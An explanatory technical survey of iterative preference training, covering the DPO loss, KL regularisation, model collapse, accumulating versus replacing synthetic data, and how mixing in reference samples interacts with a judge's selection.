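# Mixing Outside Samples into Iterative Preference Training

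## The training loop and the points where outside samples enter

Iterative preference training changes how a language model answers prompts. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one, and repeating. Developers begin with a base model, trained only to predict text, and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers to instructions before preference training. In each round of preference training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge (a person, another language model or a scoring program) ranks them, and an update makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round.

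The simplest version of this loop trains only on answers the current model has just written. Developers often add answers from the starting model, human writing, the output of other models, or answers from earlier rounds. One reason is to save money, since each round of new answers requires more computing and more judgments. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) sets this cost against the better results of repeated rounds. Another reason is to limit drift, because a model trained repeatedly on its own output can become less varied or go wrong. But added samples can also keep the model close to its starting point, when the purpose of the loop is to move it away.

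### One round

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe the basic round in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. The current model writes two answers to a sampled prompt, and the judge picks the better one. The two answers are stored as a preference pair, with the better one marked chosen and the other rejected. Once there are enough pairs, the model is updated on them, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round.

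Pipelines differ in how they score and pair answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, scored a group of answers with a reward model (a network that gives each answer a numerical score) and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest. For mathematics, they checked final results with a program and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. They skipped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because no pair was possible. A correct solution from elsewhere would make a pair possible for a problem that the model always fails, which is one of the more concrete reasons to want outside samples.

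Judges are noisy, and the standard description of the noise is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that the judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. The better answer wins 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

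### KL divergence, beta and the DPO loss

Chasing reward alone would let the model go anywhere the judge happens to score highly, including into nonsense that fools it. So the usual objective charges for distance from a reference model, a frozen copy that is most often the model as it stood before preference training. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

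Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the current model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers, a current model that splits it 80/20 has a divergence of 0.19, and one that splits it 99/1 has a divergence of 0.64.

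Training then aims for the highest average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ is a strength parameter that the developer sets. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the same two evenly matched answers get rewards of 1 and 0, the ideal model picks the better one 52% of the time at $\beta = 10$, barely more than half. At $\beta = 1$ it picks the better one 73% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds favor that answer by about 22,000 to 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference and toward the answers the judge prefers.

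Rafailov and colleagues turned this into a training recipe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Read backwards, the formula expresses the reward as $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels when one subtracts two rewards. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss, a number that training pushes down, with no separate reward model in it:

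$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose").

Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. Before any update, the current model is identical to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. Now suppose an update reverses the two probabilities, doubling the chosen answer's and halving the rejected answer's. With $\beta = 1$, the bracket is $0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386$, its sigmoid is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.223. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the same update lowers the loss only to 0.626. To reach 0.223, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one would have to grow by a factor of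 about a million instead of four. Spread over two answers of 200 tokens each, that is a change of about 3.5% in the probability of each token.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the chosen answer falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the rejected one falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the loss is again 0.223 at $\beta = 1$, even though the chosen answer is now half as likely. The probability that both answers lost has moved to answers that nobody ranked.

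### Online and on-policy

The terms "online" and "on-policy" cause a lot of confusion in the literature. Training is online if new answers arrive as the model changes, and offline if the dataset was complete before training began. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained, so data are strictly on-policy only if the current model wrote them, and off-policy otherwise.

*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes online from on-policy training by how many times per run the model stops to write new answers and have them judged. Its runs on summarising Reddit posts lasted 625 updates. A run is offline if answers are collected only once, at the start, and on-policy if they are collected at every update. A run with two collections, about 312 updates apart, is online, but most of its training is off-policy. By update 600, for example, the model is learning from answers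 written by a version nearly 300 updates older. Lanchantin and colleagues varied a similar setting, with intermediate runs that refreshed the answer-writing model every 100, 10 or 5 updates.

Some papers use "on-policy" less strictly. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, count an answer as on-policy if it comes from either the current model or the starting model, and note that this departs from usage in reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the "on-policy" answers all come from the starting model, so after the first update both the on-policy and off-policy data are outside samples. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) uses "on-policy" for training on pairs where the current model wrote one answer and a larger teacher model wrote the other.

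*P²-DPO* (2026), which studies models that read images, uses the word most broadly, for any answer with more than a negligible probability under the reference model. The paper's reason is that DPO cannot teach an answer that the reference would never give. Mathematically, this is true only of answers with a probability of exactly zero, which language models do not assign. Answers that are merely very improbable may be hard to teach, but the mathematics does not rule them out.

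### What counts as an outside sample

An outside sample is any training text that the current model did not write in the current round. There are four kinds.

Samples from the reference or base model are the easiest to get and the most conservative, since they come from earlier versions of the model being trained. A base model continues text in all the styles of its training data, while a reference model has usually already been trained to behave as an assistant.

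Human text includes demonstrations written for training and ordinary writing collected for other reasons. It can contain things that no version of the model would have produced.

Most public preference datasets consist mainly of output from models other than the one being trained. UltraFeedback, which Li and Khashabi used, has 60,000 prompts with answers from a pool of different models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies models that train on each other's selected output, so the judges who select one model's output also influence another model.

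The model's own earlier answers are the hardest outside samples to notice, because they enter training whenever a pipeline collects new answers less often than it updates the model. The summaries above that were 300 updates old are an example.

### Four points of entry

The same sentence can do quite different things to the model depending on where it enters the round.

An outside sample can enter before the ranking, as one more candidate. In an experiment in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), the current model wrote one new answer to each prompt, and a ranking model compared it with the two outside answers already in the dataset. If the new answer was better, an outside answer could become the rejected one. Because the ranking model decides which answer is preferred, a bad outside sample does limited harm, provided the ranking model correctly rates it as bad.

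The developer can also skip the judge and assign the sides by author. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a dataset of 264,806 pairs in which a model with 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen answer and its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling wrote every rejected one. The bet is that the larger model is better often enough. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out what ideal DPO training does with such data. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two sides are drawn independently, the result is

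$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

If an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, training doubles its weight at $\beta = 1$ and multiplies it by 1,024 at $\beta = 0.1$. The formula has no term for a judge's verdict, so any trait that distinguishes the source of the chosen answers from the source of the rejected ones counts as preferred, whether that trait is accuracy or length. Reference output pushes the model away from its starting point when it is on the rejected side and pulls the model back when it is on the chosen side.

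Using a judge doesn't remove the problem of irrelevant differences. The open-model report *Olmo 3* (2025) combined pairs labelled by who wrote each answer with pairs ranked by a GPT model, and found that the gains from the two added up. Before filtering, both sets leaned towards longer chosen answers by similar amounts. At the 80th percentile, the chosen answer was 564 tokens longer in the first set and 538 in the second.

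A model can be trained to imitate outside text directly, without rankings or rejected answers. The loss is then $-\ln \pi(y\mid x)$, as in ordinary fine-tuning. If the model gives a human-written answer a probability of 0.2, the loss on that answer is 1.61, and it falls to 0.92 when the probability reaches 0.4. Training raises the probability of every sample, good or bad. Training on assigned pairs can have much the same effect. Pan and colleagues show that DPO with fixed chosen answers and fresh rejected ones from the current model essentially imitates the chosen answers. Their formula gives a similar result when the rejected answers come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$. The ideal model then reproduces $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen answers.

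Finally, a developer can rank only the current model's answers and then add a batch of outside samples to the winners. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) study a simple version of this in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. The model writes $K$ answers, a judge picks one, and the next model trains on a mixture with a share $\alpha$ of reference samples and a share $1-\alpha$ of picked answers. The next model trains only on picked answers when $\alpha = 0$ and returns to the reference every round when $\alpha = 1$. They point out that this loop is related to DPO but is not DPO itself, because the model imitates the winners instead of training on pairs.

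### Reference samples and a reference term

Most preference training already uses a reference model, but this doesn't necessarily mean training on reference *samples*. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses a loop in which the current model writes every answer. The original reference model only supplies the probabilities in the denominators of the loss, so that each update measures change against it.

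Zhao and colleagues call the roles of the KL term and mixing analogous, and both do hold the model near an anchor. But the KL term multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the judge's scores, while mixing adds a fixed share of reference samples. If the reference model gives an answer 10% of the time and the judge scores it 1 point below the alternative, the ideal model under a KL term with $\beta = 0.1$ gives it about five times in a million. If reference samples instead make up 20% of the data, the answer's probability cannot fall below 2%, however low the judge scores it and however many rounds go by.

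The reference model can also change during training. Xu and colleagues reset it to whichever version of the model wrote the latest answers, and *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) updates it every few steps. A changing reference limits how far the model moves in each step but not how far it moves in total. Samples from the starting model, by contrast, pull it towards the same place in every round.

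To see how strong that pull is, suppose a model gives two possible answers, A and B, 50% of the time each. It writes two answers per prompt, and when they differ, the judge picks A 80% of the time. Training on the winners alone raises A's share to 65% in the first round and toward 100% over repeated rounds. If a fifth of the training data is instead reference samples, which stay half A and half B, the first round raises A to 62%, only slightly less. But if the model were already at 90%, selection would raise A to about 95% among the winners, and the reference samples would lower its share of the mixture to 86%, leaving the model below where it started. The two effects balance at 83%.

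B then survives in one answer out of six. This is a failure if B is a harmful answer that training was supposed to remove, but a benefit if B is a sound answer that the judge rates slightly lower. Without the added samples, the loop would have erased B. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of lock-in for training on selected output alone.

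## Replacing or accumulating data when nothing is selected

Without a judge in the loop, a model imitates its own output. Each version trains on text the previous one wrote, and nothing marks any of that text as better or worse. Changes from round to round come from chance and imperfect training. Most research on this loop grew out of concern about future models training on earlier models' output from the web. That research matters here because it isolates drift, one of the reasons for adding outside samples.

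A coin example shows how drift works. Suppose a model should give heads half the time, but the 100 flips it learns from include 53 heads. It will then give heads 53% of the time. The next model trains on 100 flips generated by the first and may land on 49% or 58%. The error in each round is small, but nothing pulls the share back to 50%, and if it reaches 0% or 100% it stays there. Rare answers disappear first. An answer that should appear 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of 100 samples, and a model that copies frequencies exactly will then never give it again.

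### The early collapse results

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, brought the problem to wide attention under the name model collapse. They described an early stage, in which a model loses rare material, and a late stage, in which it confuses distinct kinds of data and no longer resembles the original. They also proved a mathematical version, in which a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to data drawn from the previous curve. The spread shrinks to zero, while the expected error of the center grows without limit.

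Their language-model result was milder. When a 125-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on its own text, its perplexity rose and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critical review of this literature. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At 10, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.) Even 10% real data greatly reduced the decline in performance, according to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI.

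Alemohammad and colleagues ran similar loops with image generators. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), they compared training on synthetic (model-made) images alone, adding synthetic images to a fixed set of real ones, and adding new real images every round. Only adding new real images every round prevented a decline.

### Why accumulated data keep the error bounded

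Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, noticed that most of this work replaced the data each round, training only on the newest synthetic batch. They asked what happens if the data accumulate instead, so that each round trains on the original real data plus every synthetic batch so far.

Linear regression gives an exact answer. Let the truth be $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, where $x$ has $d$ coordinates, $w^*$ is a fixed set of weights and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $n$ examples. It then predicts $y$ for the same inputs, the procedure adds fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model trains on the result. If data are replaced, the estimate inherits all the old noise and takes on a full dose of new noise in every round. Its error after $t$ rounds, counting the first fit, is

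$$E_{\text{replace}}(t) = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\; t.$$

If data accumulate, the newest batch in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise shifts the estimate only $1/i$ as far. The error is a squared distance, so that round contributes $1/i^2$:

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}(t) = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

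The sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ stays below 1.645. With 10 coordinates, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 rounds, the error is 10 if data are replaced and 0.163 if they accumulate.

The larger size of an accumulated dataset explains only part of the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out a halfway case, where each round discards the old data but draws a synthetic batch as large as the accumulated set would have been. The error then grows like the logarithm of $t$, reaching about 0.52 after 100 rounds in the example. That is far below the 10 reached under plain replacement, but the error still grows without bound. Keeping the old data bounds the error because they hold each new model near the earlier ones.

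They then ran the comparison on small language models, using TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so "real" here only means "from outside the loop". In each round, they trained a new model from scratch for one pass over that round's dataset. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

| Model | First model | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 4, replace with a larger batch |
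|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not run |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

By the tenth round of replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss had reached 2.91, and its perplexity had risen from about 6 to about 18. Sampling at temperature 0.3, which makes likely tokens even more likely, raised the loss to 9.85.

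Surprisingly, every loss in the accumulation column fell. This is probably because one pass was too little training, rather than because the models learned something from their own output. On a fifth of the dataset, one pass over the real stories gave a loss of 2.56, and adding three synthetic batches brought it down to 2.28. Three passes over the same real stories, with no synthetic text, gave 1.99.

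Outputs can also lose variety while the loss stays stable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same test with an image model trained on photographs of faces. Accumulating data preserved large differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated faces, and the test error still rose slowly.

### A fixed training budget

Accumulation requires more compute each round, since the hundredth round trains on a hundred batches. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, studied a version that avoids this growth by keeping all the data but training each round on a random subsample of constant size. The original data's share of the subsample shrinks over time, to about a tenth in the tenth round.

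In all five settings tested, which included fine-tuning language models and training small ones from scratch, error under subsampling rose faster than under full accumulation but more slowly than under replacement. It usually leveled off. A plausible reason is that a new batch is still only a small part of the pool, so its noise counts for less each round, even though subsampling adds noise of its own. But Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had proved it.

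Kazdan and colleagues also confirmed the basic contrast on larger language models. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 real examples of instruction-following, and then on the models' own answers. Loss on real data rose under replacement but not under accumulation. They also derived the exact limit for the bell curve under accumulation. With 100 samples a round, the model keeps 98.4% of the original variance on average, whereas replacement would leave none.

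Their last experiment is the most useful for anyone deciding what to put in a training set. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model on many combinations of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones helped, and the best number of synthetic examples was also around 1,024. Above 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always hurt. Some purely real datasets beat mixtures that contained ten times as many real examples. That seems like a lot of damage from ordinary model output, and it probably depends on the test, which measured how well the model predicted more text from the same source as the real examples.

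### Fresh real data in every round

So far, all the real data arrived at the start. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyze a loop that receives some new real data every time. Their model is about as simple as a language model can be. It has one context and a list of possible next tokens, and it estimates each token's probability by counting. In round $t$, it sees $n_t$ samples. A mixing share $\alpha_t$ of them comes from the true distribution and the rest from the previous model, and the training procedure does not know which are which. If $R_t$ is the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, then

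$$R_t = \frac{n_0}{n_t}R_0 + \frac{n_t-1}{n_t}(1-\alpha_t)^2 R_{t-1}.$$

The first term is new sampling noise, which shrinks as the batch grows. The second is the old error, which passes on only through the synthetic part of the data. With $n$ samples in every round and a constant share $\alpha$, the error settles where the two terms reproduce it exactly:

$$R_\infty = \frac{R_0}{1-\frac{n-1}{n}(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

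For 1,000 samples a round, the formula gives the limits below. For comparison, the last column shows the error of a model trained only on one round's fresh samples.

| Mixing share $\alpha$ | Fresh real samples per round | Limiting error | Error from the fresh samples alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 $R_0$ | no samples |
| 0.01 | 10 | 48 $R_0$ | 100 $R_0$ |
| 0.1 | 100 | 5.2 $R_0$ | 10 $R_0$ |
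| 0.5 | 500 | 1.3 $R_0$ | 2 $R_0$ |

The first 1% of fresh data removes 95% of the limiting error. The synthetic samples also help. When the share of fresh data is small, the mixture has about half the error of the fresh samples alone, because the previous model retains information from the fresh samples of earlier rounds.

The limit of 1,000 $R_0$ is the error of a model that has put all its probability on a single token, and the loop takes a very long time to get there. The chance that two tokens drawn from the model differ falls by 0.1% a round on average, so it takes about 690 rounds to halve. After ten rounds, the error is about 11 $R_0$, having grown nearly linearly, as in the regression. Few preference-training pipelines run for more than a handful of rounds, so the early growth rate matters more to them than the limit.

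With a constant batch size, no mixing share gets the error below $R_0$, but growing batches can. If $\alpha$ stays above some fixed positive level and $n_t$ grows without limit, the noise term vanishes, the inherited error shrinks by a constant factor every round, and $R_t$ goes to zero. Suppose the first batch has 1,000 samples and each later batch is 1,000 larger than the last, with a tenth of it fresh. The error first rises to 1.39 $R_0$ in the second round, then drops below $R_0$ in the eighth and reaches 0.80 $R_0$ in the tenth. The share of fresh data can even fall toward zero if it falls slowly enough. For example, a share of $1/t$ works if the batches grow as $t^2$.

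This is a wasteful way to learn, though. By the eighth round, the loop in the example has taken in 5,400 real samples, counting the first batch, and a model trained on those alone would have an error of 0.19 $R_0$. The result is therefore reassuring mainly for people who can't tell real samples from synthetic ones, since anyone who can would do better to keep only the real ones.

Accumulation without fresh data cannot do any of this, because synthetic samples depend only on the first dataset and on random draws. If any estimate based on those samples is averaged over all possible draws, the result depends on the first dataset alone. For any convex loss (roughly, one where averaging several estimates does no worse than picking one of them at random), this averaged estimate is, on average, at least as accurate as the original. So the synthetic samples contain no information about the truth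 that isn't already in the first dataset. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that this limits only the best possible use of the first dataset. A particular model may have used it badly, which is why the undertrained TinyStories models had room to improve.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a small GPT-2 model on film plots from Wikipedia. Training on synthetic plots alone clearly failed, but the other results are hard to interpret because the write-up contradicts itself. It gives the share of fresh plots in one setting as both one quarter and three quarters, and describes another setting as both improving and failing to improve.

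### Is collapse inevitable?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, came to what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They argue that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, however large the dataset gets. (*Context Collapse* (2026) gives their figure as 0.1%. The theory has no threshold, so either number is just an illustration.) They too use linear regression, but the synthetic examples come from a source with the wrong weights. Writing $\alpha$ for the real share again and $c^2$ for the mismatch between the two sources, the error for large $n$ is roughly

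$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2c^2.$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which sets a floor on the error. With 100 coordinates, unit noise and $c^2 = 1$, a dataset that is 1% synthetic has a floor of 0.0001. The sampling error is larger than that until the dataset reaches a million examples, so the floor would be too small to notice with 50,000. At 10% synthetic, the floor is 0.01, and the sampling error falls to that level at 10,000 examples.

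Dohmatob and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 models on short stories is consistent with this. The synthetic stories were good, and mixing them in slowed the models' improvement as the data grew. The researchers expected a plateau to follow, but the models had not reached one.

The floor depends on $c^2$ staying fixed. In Bakshi and Chakraborty's loop, the synthetic data come from a model whose own errors are shrinking, so the mismatch shrinks too. Dohmatob and colleagues also analyze that loop and find an error equal to the all-real error divided by $1-(1-\alpha)^2$. For large $n$, this is the same limit that Bakshi and Chakraborty derive, so the pessimistic and optimistic papers agree on the mathematics of fresh data. But Dohmatob and colleagues doubt that the loop is practical, since it takes a lot of real data and many rounds. In their simulations, five rounds with an even mix of real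 and synthetic data did worse than training on the real half alone. By the formula, the mixture does better in the long run, but after five rounds about a thousandth of the original mismatch remains, which may be enough to matter with a large dataset.

Some of the remaining dispute seems to be about words. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some papers mean that the error grows without limit, and others mean any increase in error over training on real data. Others mean shrinking variety, the loss of rare cases, the blurring of distinct kinds of data, or the appearance of things that were never in the original. Even the same graph has been read in opposite ways. In Alemohammad and colleagues' work on generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. They took this as evidence of collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues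 took it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes collapse with such a plateau as "mitigated".

The earlier regression example also gives different answers under the two definitions. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the error is 0.163, only 1.6 times the first model's, so the model has not collapsed by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition. But it has trained on 11,100 examples, and if all of them had been real, the error would be about 0.0009. By a definition based on the value of extra data, the collapse is nearly total, because the 99 additional batches did not reduce the error.

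Schaeffer and colleagues go further and argue that the alarming versions of model collapse rest on unrealistic assumptions, above all that old data vanish after each round, when in practice existing web data remain available. They expect no runaway growth in error for large models trained on web data, but they expect some rare material to disappear and leave open how much. Several of them also wrote the accumulation papers, so this is one side's account of the dispute, though the point about definitions holds regardless.

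Schaeffer and colleagues' realism argument is about pretraining on the web, and it transfers poorly to preference training. A preference loop often discards the previous round's answers. It also starts each round from the previous model's weights, which they call unrealistic for frontier pretraining. Those weights preserve much of what the model learned earlier, even when the old data are gone. Models trained from scratch in every round, like the ones on TinyStories, lack this protection.

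### Repeated self-training of OLMo 2

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of that situation in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They continued pretraining two open models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, on the models' own text for three rounds. Each round used a billion newly generated tokens and started from the previous round's weights. The models generated text either with no prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

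Both models got slightly worse. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on prompt length, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original corpus rose from 11.0 to about 12 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to between 10.1 and 10.2 for the larger, although the larger model's perplexity first improved to 9.3 after one round of generating text without a prompt. When the smaller model generated text without a prompt, its biggest drop was on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, from 29.0 to 26.0. This would be expected if models lose rare facts first, though a separate measure of the generated text's variety did not track the scores.

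This decline is slow, unlike in the TinyStories results. The generated text deteriorated faster. When GPT-4o compared the smaller model's unprompted samples with the original corpus, it rated the corpus better 86% of the time after one round and 98% after three.

Nakamura and colleagues checked whether the extra training was at fault, rather than the text. One round on a billion real tokens from the developers' second-stage corpus raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, while one round on synthetic text lowered the larger model to 64.5. (Another control, on the first-stage corpus, put the smaller model at 66.3, above the larger model's starting score. That is hard to believe after a billion more tokens of the same kind of text, and may be an error.)

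They also had the smaller model generate three times as much text as needed, then kept the most predictable third, the least predictable third or the middle third, as measured by the model's own probabilities. Keeping the middle third worked best, and it left the average at its starting value of 59.9. This filtering is already a kind of selection, but it adds no new information because it relies only on the model's own probabilities.

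Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the self-improvement reported by other groups must come from information that people add through prompts, tasks and filters. They did not test such methods, so this is an inference, but it agrees with Bakshi and Chakraborty's proof. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* likewise reports that earlier work has prevented decline by adding fresh real data or a verifier that chooses which synthetic samples to keep.

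A judge in a preference loop is a verifier of this sort. Its rankings depend on what people want or on whether an answer is correct, and the model's first dataset determines neither. The proof that synthetic data add nothing therefore no longer applies. A judge also changes what counts as an error. The measurements in this section all treat the original data as the target, but preference training aims to move the model away from some of that data. If a model stops giving harmful answers that were common in its original training text, its measured error rises.

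## Adding reference samples to a loop with a judge

A judge changes the model even when sampling and training are perfect, because some answers win more often than others. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the long-run effect. Its motivating example is Midjourney, which shows a user four images for each prompt. The user enlarges a favorite, and only the enlarged images go into JourneyDB, a public dataset that later models can train on. This selection has much the same effect as preference training, though nobody set it up for that purpose.

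### Selection without mixing

In their model of the loop, the current model writes $K$ answers, the judge picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The judge picks answer $y_k$ with probability $e^{r(y_k)}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all $K$ candidates, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two answers. Selection then multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor $H$:

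$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,H_t(y), \qquad H_t(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right].$$

The average runs over the other $K-1$ candidates. The factor is above 1 for answers that win more than their share of comparisons and below 1 for those that win less. It cannot exceed $K$, since an answer can at best win every comparison it enters. With very many candidates, the randomness from sampling them averages out, and the factor becomes $e^{r(y)}$ divided by its current average.

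For example, suppose every answer either has some trait or lacks it. The judge gives answers with the trait three times the weight of the others (a reward difference of about 1.1), and 10% of the model's answers have it at the start. With very many candidates, each round triples the odds of the trait, from 1:9 to 1:3, then 1:1, then 3:1. The share of answers with the trait reaches 96% after five rounds and approaches 100% with further rounds. With only two candidates, the first round raises that share to 14.5% instead of 25%.

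The rule assumes that the next model learns only by imitating the winners and reproduces their distribution exactly, as if it had unlimited samples. A real network trained with DPO also learns from rejected answers, trains on a finite batch, and changes the probability of answers outside that batch. The theorems in this section therefore cover only the effects of selection and mixing, and don't prove anything about DPO runs on real networks.

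Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^r$ rises every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\max}}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the answers the starting model can give. The gain depends on the variance because a judge can only choose between answers that differ. In the example, the variance is 1 when half the answers have the trait and 0.04 when 99% do.

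The same inequality implies that the variance shrinks to zero. The average can never exceed $e^{r_{\max}}$, so the gains over all rounds have a finite sum, and each gain is at least a fixed multiple of the variance. The model can't stall at a mediocre reward, because selection never reduces the share of the best answers, and there is variance as long as worse answers remain beside them. In theory, answers that tie for best keep their original proportions relative to one another. In a real loop, the random drift that occurs even without selection would gradually erode the variety among them too.

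With very many candidates, $t$ rounds of selection produce exactly the ideal model under the KL objective with $\beta = 1/t$, where the KL term is measured from the starting model. Five rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.2$ and ten rounds to $\beta = 0.1$. Only the number of rounds limits how far this loop moves.

All of this holds even if the judge's picks reflect preferences that nobody intended, because the reward is whatever explains those picks. Ferbach and colleagues showed this with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 picks. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes, as expected. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever label it chose. This reward doesn't explicitly favor any class, but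 the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more unequal.

A small bias is enough for this. Suppose the classifier averages 95% confidence on one class and 90% on another, and the reward is five times the confidence (the scale used for airplanes). The average rewards then differ by 0.25. With very many candidates, ten rounds turn even odds between the two classes into 12 to 1.

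### Mixing after selection

When Ferbach and colleagues made two thirds of each round's data real images, the class proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before leveling off. In a loop without a judge, real data draw a drifting model back toward the original distribution. Adding a judge changes this, because selection would move even a model that matched that distribution exactly. The loop instead settles on a compromise between the original distribution and the judge's preferences.

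Zhao and colleagues analyzed that compromise in more detail. With a mixing share $\alpha$ of reference samples, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(y) = \alpha\, p_{\text{ref}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\, p_t(y)\, H_t(y).$$

They divide the problem into four cases, based on whether reference samples are mixed in and whether the number of candidates is finite or infinite (an idealization).

| Candidates | No mixing ($\alpha = 0$) | Mixing ($0 < \alpha < 1$) |
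|---|---|---|
| Finite $K$ | Converges to the best-rated answers, but small judge errors can change the limit completely | Converges and is stable if $\alpha > 1 - 1/K$; open for smaller shares |
| Infinite $K$ | Same limit and same instability | Converges to a limit with an explicit formula, for any $\alpha > 0$ if the best-rated answers have some probability at the start |

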